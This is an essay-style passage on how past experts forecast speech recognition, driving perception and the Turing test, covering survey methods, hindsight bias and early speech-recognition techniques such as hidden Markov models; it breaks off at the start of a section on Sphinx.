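# Forecasts of speech recognition, driving perception and the Turing test, and the order in which they were reached

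## The three tasks and what it means to reach one

For decades, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) treated three tasks as major goals of their field: recognizing speech, seeing well enough to drive, and passing as human in conversation. Speech recognition means turning spoken words into text. Driving depends on perception, which means identifying and locating things around the machine, such as road edges, vehicles and people, from sensor data. The usual standard for conversation is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must decide whether the other party is a person or a machine. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 and forecast how well machines would do at it.

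Speech looked like a way into the rest of AI. Turing suggested giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and then teaching it English, so that hearing would come before thinking. But according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2010) reproduced on his blog, a machine turned out to need a good deal of intelligence to understand speech at all. Driving mattered mainly for its consequences. When Katja Grace (2016), of the research group AI Impacts, collected tasks for a survey of AI researchers, one aim was to include tasks tied to large changes in the world, such as replacing all drivers. Conversation tests language, the ability that most plainly sets people apart, and a judge can steer the talk to any subject, so a machine should not be able to pass with a narrow trick.

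A popular account holds that AI's achievements came in the wrong order. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a version of it in remarks quoted in the essay *Sam Altman* (Ivanov, 2023). He said "everybody thought" AI would take over physical labor first, then mental work, and creativity last or never, but the opposite seems to be happening. By the expected order, driving should have come well before conversation. Saylor Academy's *The Turing Test for Intelligence*, apparently from 2012, fits the account because it lists cars that drive themselves among AI's successes and asks whether computers will pass the Turing test by 2029.

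Others remember a different ranking. Kai-Fu Lee, who chose speech recognition for his doctorate in the 1980s, recalls in *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026) that it seemed more tractable than computer vision or general language understanding. Someone with that view would not be surprised that speech recognition came first. Whether the order was unexpected therefore depends on whose expectations are meant, and there is no reason to assume that the experts ever agreed.

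### Errors of timing and errors of order

A forecast covering several tasks can be wrong about timing, if all the tasks are reached earlier or later than predicted. It can also be wrong about order, if one task is reached before another that was predicted to come first. The following dates are invented.

| Task | Forecast | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting parcels | 2000 | 2010 | 2002 |
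| Folding laundry | 2010 | 2020 | 2016 |
| Writing a sonnet | 2020 | 2030 | 2014 |

In the first outcome, every task is reached ten years later than forecast, but in the forecast order. In the second, the dates are off by less than five years on average, but the order is wrong because machines write sonnets before they fold laundry.

The arithmetic of overtaking is simple. Let a task's error be its actual date minus its forecast date, so that lateness counts as positive. If the forecast puts task A before task B, then B overtakes A exactly when

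error of A − error of B > forecast date of B − forecast date of A.

Laundry came 6 years late and sonnets 6 years early. This 12-year difference exceeded the 10-year gap between their forecasts, so sonnets came first. If every task is delayed by the same amount, however long, their order doesn't change. A change in order means little when the forecasts were close together, since ordinary errors of a year or two can cause it.

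The two errors call for different explanations. If everything is late, the forecasters probably misjudged something common to the whole field, such as the growth of computing power. If one task overtakes another by a wide margin, they misjudged the tasks' relative difficulty. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told Communications of the ACM that deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, took off later than he expected and then moved faster, with speech recognition the first field to change. Someone surprised by the timing could still have ranked the tasks correctly.

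### Three dates for one milestone

A milestone is a stated task for which one can date the first achievement by a machine. Choosing that date is difficult because most tasks have at least three candidates. The demonstration date is when a system first did the task under favorable conditions. The parity date is when a system first matched people on an agreed measure. The routine-use date is when ordinary people could rely on machines for the task.

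For driving, these dates are far apart. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving for five years, traces the first demonstrations to the 1980s in an interview excerpted in *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, and mentions a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. In 1995 the university's Navlab 5 drove 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, steering itself for more than 98% of the way (Lindahl, 2026). In about 2014 Karpathy rode around Palo Alto with Waymo, Google's self-driving project, found the ride perfect, and thought the finished product was very close. A decade later he still described self-driving as "not even near done".

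In the late 1980s Lee, also at Carnegie Mellon, built a system that recognized continuous speech from people it had not trained on. Its word accuracy was 96%, in a task limited to about a thousand words and a fixed grammar. If this counts as the demonstration of speech recognition, driving was demonstrated first, by the truck of 1986. Speech recognition came into routine use first, however. Lee's interviewer, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, took it for granted that software would easily transcribe their conversation, while driving was, by Karpathy's account, unfinished. This difference in order depends on what counts as speech recognition. Bell Labs had machines that recognized spoken digits before Lee's work, and anyone who accepts a ten-word vocabulary as speech recognition may well put speech first in both demonstration and routine use.

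The same problem affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), attributes much of the apparent disagreement to forecasters predicting different things: technical capability, deployment, or the transformation of society. But it also finds that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Better definitions will therefore resolve only some of the disputes about dates.

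### How to read a survey

Much of the evidence about what experts expected comes from surveys. Their main result is usually the median forecast, the date with as many answers before it as after it.

Some surveys report a slightly different quantity under the same name. In the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of dates and probabilities. They fitted a rising probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. That year can differ from the middle respondent's even-odds date. Suppose three people put the probability of a task being achieved within twenty years at 60%, 50% and 0%. The middle person's even-odds date is twenty years away, but the average probability at that point is only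 about 37%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% later.

A 50% date is the year by which an event is forecast to be as likely as not to have happened, not a prediction that it will happen in that year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition of the survey, in which the forecast chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

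An ordinary median depends only on the order of the answers, so a respondent's "never" can count as later than every date. The 2023 survey used averaged curves, for which Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years and found that the exact size of this upper limit made no difference. Discarding the "never" answers, however, can make the median earlier. If five people answer 2020, 2025, 2030, 2035 and 2040 and four answer "never", the median is 2040, but it drops to 2030 if the four are left out. If more than half answer "never", the group has no median date.

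The date a forecast refers to depends on how the question is worded. The 2016 survey asked when tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. That date can fall before any demonstration, because nobody has to build anything. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used the words "achieved and made public", which is close to a demonstration date. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) covers a survey that asked about the "availability" of level four vehicles (self-driving within set limits) by the end of 2019 and level five vehicles (self-driving anywhere) by the end of 2021. Availability is nearer to routine use. A forecaster could give a different date for each wording without being inconsistent.

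The draft task that Grace posted in March 2016 was to transcribe speech in a variety of accents "in a quiet environment" as well as humans can. The final version, in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), replaces "quiet" with "noisy". Lee now considers speech recognition solved as a matter of technology, with only engineering issues such as noise and cost remaining. That would settle the matter under the draft wording, but the final wording makes noise part of the task.

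The 2016 survey also set a different standard for driving than for speech. It asked about truck driving as an occupation, which counted as automated once machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. The speech question required only the performance of a typical human, so of the two medians, only the one for driving depends partly on expected costs.

Even logically equivalent questions produce different answers. In 2023 half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance that machines would be better than people at every task within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the combined date from 2047 to 2116. The 2047 date had itself moved by 13 years since the previous survey, which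 attracted far more notice than the framing effects did.

Finally, most of the people invited do not reply. The response rate was 21% in 2016 and 15% in 2023. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show what the non-respondents believed. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, tried to find out. One invited speaker had refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire", saying that any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. They pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two of the three expected human-level machines earlier than both the mean and the median of their group, and the third expected them earlier than the mean but later than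 the median. Three people who answered after a personal email are weak evidence about the views of those who still did not.

Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked, though more for some questions than for others. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. For truck driving, the two groups' forecasts were 10.2 and 10.6 years. Experts who disagree widely about AI in general may agree closely about a concrete task, but they may all be wrong about it.

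### Forecasts and recollections

Altman's "everybody thought" is a recollection, but part of it can be checked. In October 2023, Altman remarked that creativity had been easier for AI than people thought. Fortune (2023) went back to a piece Altman wrote in 2014 and found the same mistaken expectation, that creativity would be reserved for humans. The piece is good evidence that Altman expected this, but no evidence that everybody did.

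Memory is a poor substitute for such a record. In 1972, for *I Knew It Would Happen*, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of possible outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Later, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates. For events the students believed had happened, about three-quarters of them tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given (67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months). Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers, which showed an original estimate of 10% for such an event being remembered as about 58%.

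This is hindsight bias, and newer work has reproduced it. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that the average probability people gave to an outcome rose from 50% to 63% once they had learned that it occurred, even though they had been told to ignore this. Two weeks later, participants tended to repeat whichever kind of answer they had given last. If experts are similar, an account of past expectations may become more fixed each time they repeat it.

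Hindsight bias does not always make people forget their surprise, so the emphasis on surprise in the popular account of AI does not rule it out. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, even though the outcome seemed less foreseeable to them than it had before. Lee's memory of having found speech the tractable problem calls for some caution because it matches what followed, although the choice of thesis topic is itself a kind of record of Lee's view at the time.

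Printed quotations need checking as well. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their sources, discusses a 1970 *Life* magazine article that quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and much later recalled sharing a colleague's view that the wait would be four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981. Minsky's published 1967 prediction that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" is better evidence than either the disputed quotation or the later memory.

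It is also rather vague. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* concludes that long-range forecasts are often too imprecise for anyone to judge their accuracy. For the three tasks, the more precise written records include five surveys of speech researchers between 1997 and 2021 and the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, and urged them to register their next forecasts in advance. Epoch AI, a research group, has since compared forecasts for 2025 with the results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the best score was 72% when the forecasters answered. Some expected it to reach about 90%, but it ended the year closer to 80%.

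## General forecasts of AI, 1957 to 1988

Early AI researchers rarely forecast speech recognition, driving and conversation together. They usually forecast machine intelligence in general, or a product that would need one of the three abilities. Working out the order they expected therefore requires comparing statements they made for different purposes.

### Simon and the chess yardstick

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics took seriously. He also expected machines to eventually handle as wide a range of problems as people do, but said only that this would happen in "a visible future". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, finds the remark unclear, though the dated forecasts around it suggest to him that Simon meant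 the next few decades. Simon gave music the same ten years as chess, which does not fit Altman's recollection that everybody expected creativity to come last or never.

The first AI researchers believed that all intelligent behavior rested on a few great principles, and that chess was as good a place as any to find them, according to a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes. They apparently gave little weight to the objection that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. If a few principles did underlie all intelligent behavior, the order of later tasks would hardly matter, since one breakthrough would bring the rest within reach.

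IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Mani (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges*, attributes Deep Blue's success to a purpose-built search chip, massive parallelism, functions for scoring positions and a database of grandmaster games. These would not help much in recognizing a word or finding the edge of a road.

Simon's most quoted forecast, from 1960, was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He went straight on to ask which jobs people would keep, even though the forecast sounds like one of human-level AI by 1980. He answered with the economic doctrine of comparative advantage. If a machine can process 100 invoices or clear 3 yards of rubble in an hour, and a person can process 10 invoices or clear 2 yards, the machine is better at both jobs. But if machines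 are scarce, a firm can move one machine-hour from rubble to invoices and ten person-hours from invoices to rubble. It then processes the same number of invoices and clears 17 more yards of rubble. People therefore end up clearing rubble, where the machine's advantage is smaller.

Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work that required flexible handling of the "relatively rough" parts of the environment, such as some manual work and operating earth-moving equipment. He expected the same of some kinds of problem solving and of services that depended on meeting people face to face. Driving has something in common with operating earth-moving equipment, and conversation with face-to-face services, so by this reasoning machines would take over both late. This order concerns routine use, though, and Simon thought machines would be technically capable of all this work by 1980.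 He did not rank driving against conversation.

### The RAND study of 1964

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked about far more technologies. Their RAND study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey, see the group's answers, and answer again. They approached about 150 people for six panels, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and returned an average of 14.5 completed questionnaires per round.

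The panel on scientific breakthroughs first proposed inventions that its members considered urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the proposals to 49 and asked each expert for the probability that each invention would arrive in each of several periods. From these they calculated the year by which each expert gave the invention an even chance of arriving, and took the median across experts. Where opinions diverged, they used later questionnaires to report the majority view and ask dissenters for their reasons.

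Two of Gordon and Helmer's panels forecast when automatic translation would arrive. The science panel's median date fell between 1971, its date for new ultra-light materials, and 1975, its date for reliable weather forecasts. The automation panel, which required the translation to be grammatically correct, gave a somewhat later date. Gordon and Helmer list the items in order of median date, so a range in the table means that the item is listed between two others with those dates.

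| Automation panel's item | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Air traffic control that tracks every aircraft | 1974 |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 |
| Automated rapid transit | 1974–1979 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making by management | 1979 |
| Robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | 1979–1990 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 |
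| Automated highways and automobile autopilots | 1990–2010 |
| Direct link between a brain and a computer | 2010 |

Neither panel's final list includes speech recognition or conversation, but the IQ item resembles the Turing test in judging a machine only by its answers. The panel had to say when a machine would "comprehend" IQ tests, and the final questionnaire explained that this meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. Before the explanation, the median answer was 1995 and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. Afterward, the median was 1990 and the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000. The experts had also seen each other's answers by then, so the explanation may not account for the whole change.

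In 1964 a group of experts predicted that a machine would do very well on a written intelligence test before cars drove themselves. The same experts expected automated rapid transit at least eleven years before automated highways. They may have thought that roads were a much harder environment than tracks, or that rebuilding the roads would be expensive.

The second reading is plausible because "automated highway" then suggested something quite different from a car that can see. According to *Computer Controlled Cars*, a proposal from Stanford, most earlier schemes had the car follow a cable buried in the roadway and used a separate device to measure the distance to the car ahead. RCA began studying such a scheme in the late 1920s and eventually gave it up. The Stanford paper instead proposed an "automatic chauffeur" that would use television cameras and rely on the same visual information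 as a human driver. A buried cable largely removes the perception problem but has to be installed in the roads. A late date for automated highways is therefore weak evidence that the panel thought perception difficult.

The order is also less certain than it looks from the medians. Gordon and Helmer found that answers varied more for more distant events. For an item whose median lay *x* years ahead, the middle half of the answers ran, on average, from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years ahead. For an item with a median of 2000, that range would typically be 1988 to 2024, which overlaps most of the range for the IQ machine, so many individual experts may well have put the car first. The date by which experts were 90% confident of an event was typically 1.8 times as far away as the date by which they gave it even odds, so even odds by 1990 would mean 90% confidence only by about 2011.

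Agreement within the panels should also be discounted somewhat. Repeated questioning narrowed the typical range of answers to about five-eighths of its original width, but Gordon and Helmer conceded that feedback puts mild, anonymous pressure on people to conform. They also partly accepted the complaint that they had not pressed dissenters hard enough for their reasons. Some answers came from volunteers from other panels who knew less about the subject.

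The forecast for machine translation was in doubt almost at once. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to, and the US government canceled its funding for the research.

### How optimistic was the field?

Muehlhauser puts the peak of excitement about AI between 1956 and 1973, but he finds that later writers commonly exaggerate it. For example, few who quote Simon's 1960 forecast mention what he said about comparative advantage. A worse example is the 1970 *Life* quotation attributed to Marvin Minsky, who disowned it. There are good reasons to distrust the reporter, Brad Darrach.

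Darrach wrote about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that Darrach described seeing the robot hurry from office to office, although the team was busy changing computers and had never demonstrated anything. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but the historian Daniel Crevier says it could hardly get along a straight corridor. Even if the quotation is genuine, it doesn't give an order in which abilities would be reached, because it describes one machine that can read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke by the same date.

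Darrach also reported that other researchers commonly asked for fifteen years instead of three to eight, and that all of them agreed such a machine would come. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) published a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when a computing system would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later still (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022. Unless opinion had changed a great deal in the two years since Darrach's article, fifteen years was a minority view in this group.

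This survey was the earliest of its kind that Muehlhauser could find, and the next was in 2005. Its results show how much the famous quotations misrepresent the field, but its questions did not cover respondents' confidence or particular tasks. The other questions were about industrial benefits, the exchange of ideas with brain research, whether human intellectual and cultural life would benefit or decline, and the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered the question about a takeover called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

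Some forecasters really were optimistic. I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 13 and 30. In 1962 he dated an explosive growth of machine intelligence to 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine that far surpassed any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962. Others were more cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider expected people and computers to work in partnership for 15 years, but added that this might turn out to be 10 or 500.

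Good's 1962 forecast is also unusual because it gives an order. Good thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which could not play checkers at all. He thought a machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more to build, and one with the young Newton's only slightly more than that. A lizard sees and moves but does not talk, so if Good was right, something like the perception needed for driving would come well before conversation. The order was already wrong in one respect, because in 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM had described a program that learned to play checkers, long before anyone had built a machine with a lizard's intelligence.

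### Grandmasters at walking to the shop

Michie, who worked at the University of Edinburgh, offered an explanation for why researchers misjudged such things. Amateurs can see that grandmaster chess is deep because they play badly. But everyone has spent most of their waking life practicing finding their way around and putting things together by hand and eye. They have become, in Michie's word, a "Grandmaster" without knowing it, so these tasks seem simpler than they are. Michie wrote that research in robotics was a quick cure for this illusion. This is an early statement of what is now called Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard, such as chess, can be easy for machines, while seeing and moving can be hard for them.

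Michie compared a flight to the moon with a walk to the tobacconist and judged the walk harder for a machine. He set out seven requirements for a minimal thinking machine, among them forming plans, recovering from errors and coping with complex, badly structured surroundings. The computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft met only one, the ability to sample its environment and switch between prepared courses of action. That was enough because a few equations described its environment and programmers had written a routine for every probable situation. On the way to the tobacconist, the stairs may be blocked, the door may be locked, and there are other people around. A vehicle exploring Mars on its own would have to meet all seven requirements, but Michie considered even that a little easier than the walk because the vehicle would not have to deal with pedestrians.

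A researcher who believed this in 1973 would not have expected driving to come early. Michie was no more optimistic about language. He called the interpretation of language "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" for machine translation, and illustrated the difficulty with an example from Terry Winograd. City councilmen refuse a group of women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. A reader uses knowledge of social and political life to decide who "they" are, and there is no obvious limit to how much of it a machine might need. Michie put both seeing and language well behind chess, without saying which of the two would come first. He still thought that primitive machines with all seven abilities were "not very far off".

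### Imagined products, 1973 and 1974

In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues asked about specific products they thought progress in AI might lead to, rather than about AI in general. In a Delphi study, experts in the field estimated when each product would have a prototype and a commercial version. Prototype dates are close to demonstration dates, while commercial dates are closer to routine use. The same four researchers described the study again in *Intelligent machines are on the way* (IEEE Spectrum, 1974), with prototype dates based on 41 experts' answers. The table shows the products nearest to speech, perception and conversation.

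| Product | What it had to do | State of the art in 1974 | Prototype expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-response order taker | Take spoken questions and orders, and reply aloud | About 500 catalog items | About 1980 |
| Industrial robot | Inspect and assemble products by sight and touch | Repetitive work without feedback | About 1980 |
| Robot tutor | Teach almost as well as a person, partly from spoken answers | Students could put unexpected questions to a teaching program | Early 1980s |
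| Talking typewriter | Type normal speech as accurately as a human typist | 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time | Mid-1980s |

Surprisingly, the experts expected a tutor that could hold something like a lesson before a machine that could take dictation. This may be because a tutor chooses the subject and asks the questions, so it has some idea of what the student will say, while a typist has to take down anything. The article describes a chess program that accepted spoken moves and used context in the same way. When it could not tell two moves apart by sound, it chose the one that made more sense on the board. The four researchers thought that in general a computer could not divide speech into words unless it knew the structure of the language and often the meaning too, which would mean that dictation needs much of the same knowledge as conversation.

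The products described in IEEE Spectrum include neither a self-driving car nor a machine that could talk about anything with anyone. The nearest to a self-driving car is the industrial robot, which needed vision but worked on a factory floor. The researchers did ask whether a designer should be free to build, without some kind of review, devices that moved around city streets, but they gave no date for such devices. The robot tutor corresponds only loosely to a machine that could pass the Turing test.

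These dates may be unreliable. Experts took about five hours to answer all three rounds, and some who disliked the method filled in the forms half-heartedly. Real experts tended to underrate their own expertise and novices to overrate theirs, so most people came out as "moderately expert" and the best-informed answers lost their extra weight. A separate workshop of engineers agreed that every product pictured in the article would probably be available within 15 years, by 1989. The four researchers warned that people tend to overestimate what is possible soon and underestimate what is possible later.

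### Reddy's grand challenges

In his 1988 presidential address to the main American AI society, Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University, who had worked on the chess program that took spoken moves, listed tasks for the field for the next thirty years. They included a world champion chess machine, a mathematical discovery, a translating telephone and a car that could avoid accidents. He also asked for "self-organizing" systems, which might read a chapter of a physics textbook and answer questions about it, and for factories in space that could reproduce themselves.

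Mani reviewed the list in the society's magazine in 2021. Chess had taken less than ten years. The translating telephone, which has to recognize speech before it can translate it, was mostly done, although metaphors, slang and technical language still caused mistakes. The car was "more than half the journey" along, so speech recognition had clearly come before driving.

However, Reddy set a higher standard for the second challenge than for the first. A telephone that translated well would meet the first, but the second required deaths in car accidents to fall by 80% to 90%, which would take safer cars on every road, not just one car that drove itself. Between 1988 and 2018, deaths in the United States fell by 27% relative to population and by 51% relative to miles traveled. Some of this decline had nothing to do with AI, since more cars had airbags, more people wore seatbelts and fewer drove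 drunk. If Reddy had asked only for a car that could drive itself across a city in good weather, the gap between the two challenges would have been smaller.

Parts of the 2021 assessment have dated quickly. For the textbook task, Mani could cite only a program that scored above 90% on the diagram-free multiple-choice questions from an eighth-grade science exam. Language models can now answer graduate-level science questions. In mathematics, Mani counted only minor discoveries and mentioned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an open challenge. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

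### Where the orders conflict

None of these forecasters gave dates for all three of speech recognition, driving and conversation. Reddy came closest to naming all three, but he gave everything on his list the same thirty years. The car took longer than that, so his timing was wrong, but he had not predicted an order.

The RAND automation panel is the only group that gave dates for both driving and language, and it put language first. This reverses the order in the popular account, but the panel was thinking of buried cables and written tests, so its dates offer limited support for any claim about perception and conversation. The panel also partly supports the popular account, because it expected robots to collect refuse and do housework before any machine excelled at an IQ test. Four years earlier, Simon had expected nearly the opposite, with people keeping much of the rough work while machines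 took over routine office work. Good's lizard also favors the popular order, since seeing and moving would come first and the higher abilities would follow with little extra effort.

Forecasters also disagreed about whether speech recognition or conversation would come first. The experts of 1973 expected the conversational tutor a few years before the voice typewriter. Kai-Fu Lee, choosing a thesis topic in the 1980s, thought speech more tractable than general language understanding. The two judgments are compatible if Lee meant open-ended conversation and the experts meant lessons on a set subject. Otherwise, either expert opinion changed in about ten years or Lee never shared it.

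## Speech recognition: sixty years of forecasts and methods

Experts surveyed in 1973 expected a prototype of the talking typewriter in the mid-1980s, but no machine matched professional transcribers on ordinary conversation until about 2016. In the thirty years between, researchers changed methods several times, and people who knew the field well kept expecting success within five or ten years.

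### Why speech is hard to transcribe

Speakers mostly run their words together, so a program has to identify the words and find their boundaries at the same time. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports that a modern system wrote "some of us" for "summer's" and "already" for "or radio". In both cases the system got the sounds nearly right but put the word boundaries in the wrong places.

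A speech sound also changes with the sounds around it. Kai-Fu Lee gives the example of the vowel in "bat" and "cat", which sounds the same to a listener but looks different in a spectrogram (a plot of a sound's energy over frequency and time) because the consonant before it is different. Speakers differ in pitch, speed and accent, and noise hides part of the signal. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, wrote that machines worked reasonably well with careful speakers in fairly quiet places, but that even minor noise could make them much worse.

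The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words actually spoken.

Suppose someone says "please call my sister at home tonight" and the program writes "please call sister at home to night". It has deleted "my", substituted "night" for "tonight" and inserted "to". Three errors in seven words give an error rate of 43%, although most readers would barely notice two of them.

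The measure treats all errors alike. If the speaker said "I was at home", then "I was home" and "I was not at home" both score 25%, as Harrington and colleagues point out. The rate can also exceed 100%, because a program can insert any number of words. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) found that Whisper, a speech model from OpenAI, sometimes got stuck repeating itself. In the worst case, it made more than 21 times as many errors as there were words spoken.

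### Templates, the ARPA program and expert rules

Early recognizers stored a recording of each word as a template and looked for the template closest to a new sound. Because people vary the speed at which they say a word, the programs stretched and squeezed the new recording to fit, using dynamic programming, which builds the best overall match from the best matches for shorter pieces. Lee remembers this method as the proven approach of the time, with some tiny commercial success. But every new word needed a new template, and a template of a word spoken alone was a poor match for the same word in the middle of a sentence.

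In 1971 the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) began a five-year program to get beyond recognizing single words. Its targets were in effect a forecast for 1976. By then, a system was to accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, using a 1,000-word vocabulary, an artificial grammar and a narrow subject. It could be tuned slightly to each speaker and was to take no more than a few times as long as the speech itself. It was also to misunderstand less than 10% of what people said. This target counted errors of meaning, so a system could get a small word wrong and still pass.

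Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, broadly met the targets in 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and got the meaning wrong in about 5% of the sentences from five speakers, after being tuned on 20 to 30 sentences from each. Its builders had combined the grammar and the pronunciations into one network of every permitted sentence, and the program searched this network for the path that best matched the sound. The forecast came true on time, which is unusual in this history, but the forecasters could also choose how narrow to make the task. Harpy could not take dictation, because it could recognize only sentences already in its network.

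In the 1980s DARPA set a harder task, in which the system had to understand people it had never heard before. According to Lee, most of the project relied on expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules. One of its leading figures, Victor Zue, could look at a spectrogram and read out what the speaker had said, so the spectrogram contained enough information. The researchers hoped to turn his skill into rules. Their systems began with 10% or 20% of the words right and later reached perhaps 50% or 60%. Donald Michie's remark about people being grandmasters without knowing it may apply here, because someone can read a spectrogram well without being able to state all the rules they use.

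### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model uses probabilities estimated from recordings instead of rules. The program cuts the sound into short frames, typically a hundred per second, and measures each one. The model treats a word as a sequence of states, each standing for a speech sound or part of one. The states are "hidden" because the recording doesn't show which state produced a frame. "Markov" means the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

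Each model contains two kinds of probabilities. Transition probabilities give the chance of staying in a state or moving on at the next frame. Output probabilities give the chance that a state produces a frame with certain measurements.

In a simplified example, a program has to tell the spoken letter "C" from the letter "S", and every frame is either a hiss or a tone. The model for "C" has a hissing state followed by a vowel state, and the model for "S" has them in the opposite order. From one frame to the next, each model stays in its first state with probability 0.6 or moves to its second with probability 0.4. It must reach the second state by the last frame and never leaves it. The hissing state produces a hiss with probability 0.9 and a tone with probability 0.1. The vowel state produces a tone with probability 0.8 and a hiss with probability 0.2. The recording consists of a hiss, another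 hiss and a tone.

| Letter | States for the three frames | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | hissing, hissing, vowel | 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.9) × (0.4 × 0.8) | 0.156 |
| C | hissing, vowel, vowel | 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.2) × (1 × 0.8) | 0.058 |
| S | vowel, hissing, hissing | 0.2 × (0.4 × 0.9) × (1 × 0.1) | 0.007 |
| S | vowel, vowel, hissing | 0.2 × (0.6 × 0.2) × (0.4 × 0.1) | 0.001 |

The best path for "C" is about 22 times as probable as the best path for "S", so the program chooses "C". The path for "C" also puts the boundary between consonant and vowel after the second frame, although nobody marked it.

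Three seconds of speech contain about 300 frames, which allow far too many paths for a program to list. The Viterbi algorithm instead keeps only the best path into each state at each frame. It can safely drop the others because any continuation open to a worse path into a state is also open to the best one. Lee describes the algorithm as a more general form of the dynamic programming used with templates.

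The program must also account for how likely the words are. It looks for the words *W* that make P(*W*) × P(sound | *W*) as large as possible. The models of sound give P(sound | *W*), and a language model gives P(*W*), often by estimating how likely each word is after the previous one or two. If the earlier words made "S" fifty times as likely as "C", the program would write "S", because that outweighs the 22 to 1 odds for "C" from the sound.

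To train the models, researchers start with rough probabilities, which the program uses to estimate which frames belong to which states. It then recalculates the probabilities from those estimates and repeats the process. More recordings give better estimates, which is why Fred Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, said "there's no data like more data". A program that builds words out of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, can recognize a word from its dictionary pronunciation, without a recording of it. Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, told the ACM (2017) that this move away from word templates was a paradigm shift.

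### Sphinx

Lee judged speech easier than vision or general language because computing was still slow and expensive. Speech recognition only had to convert sound into text, and a researcher could confine it to a limited subject.

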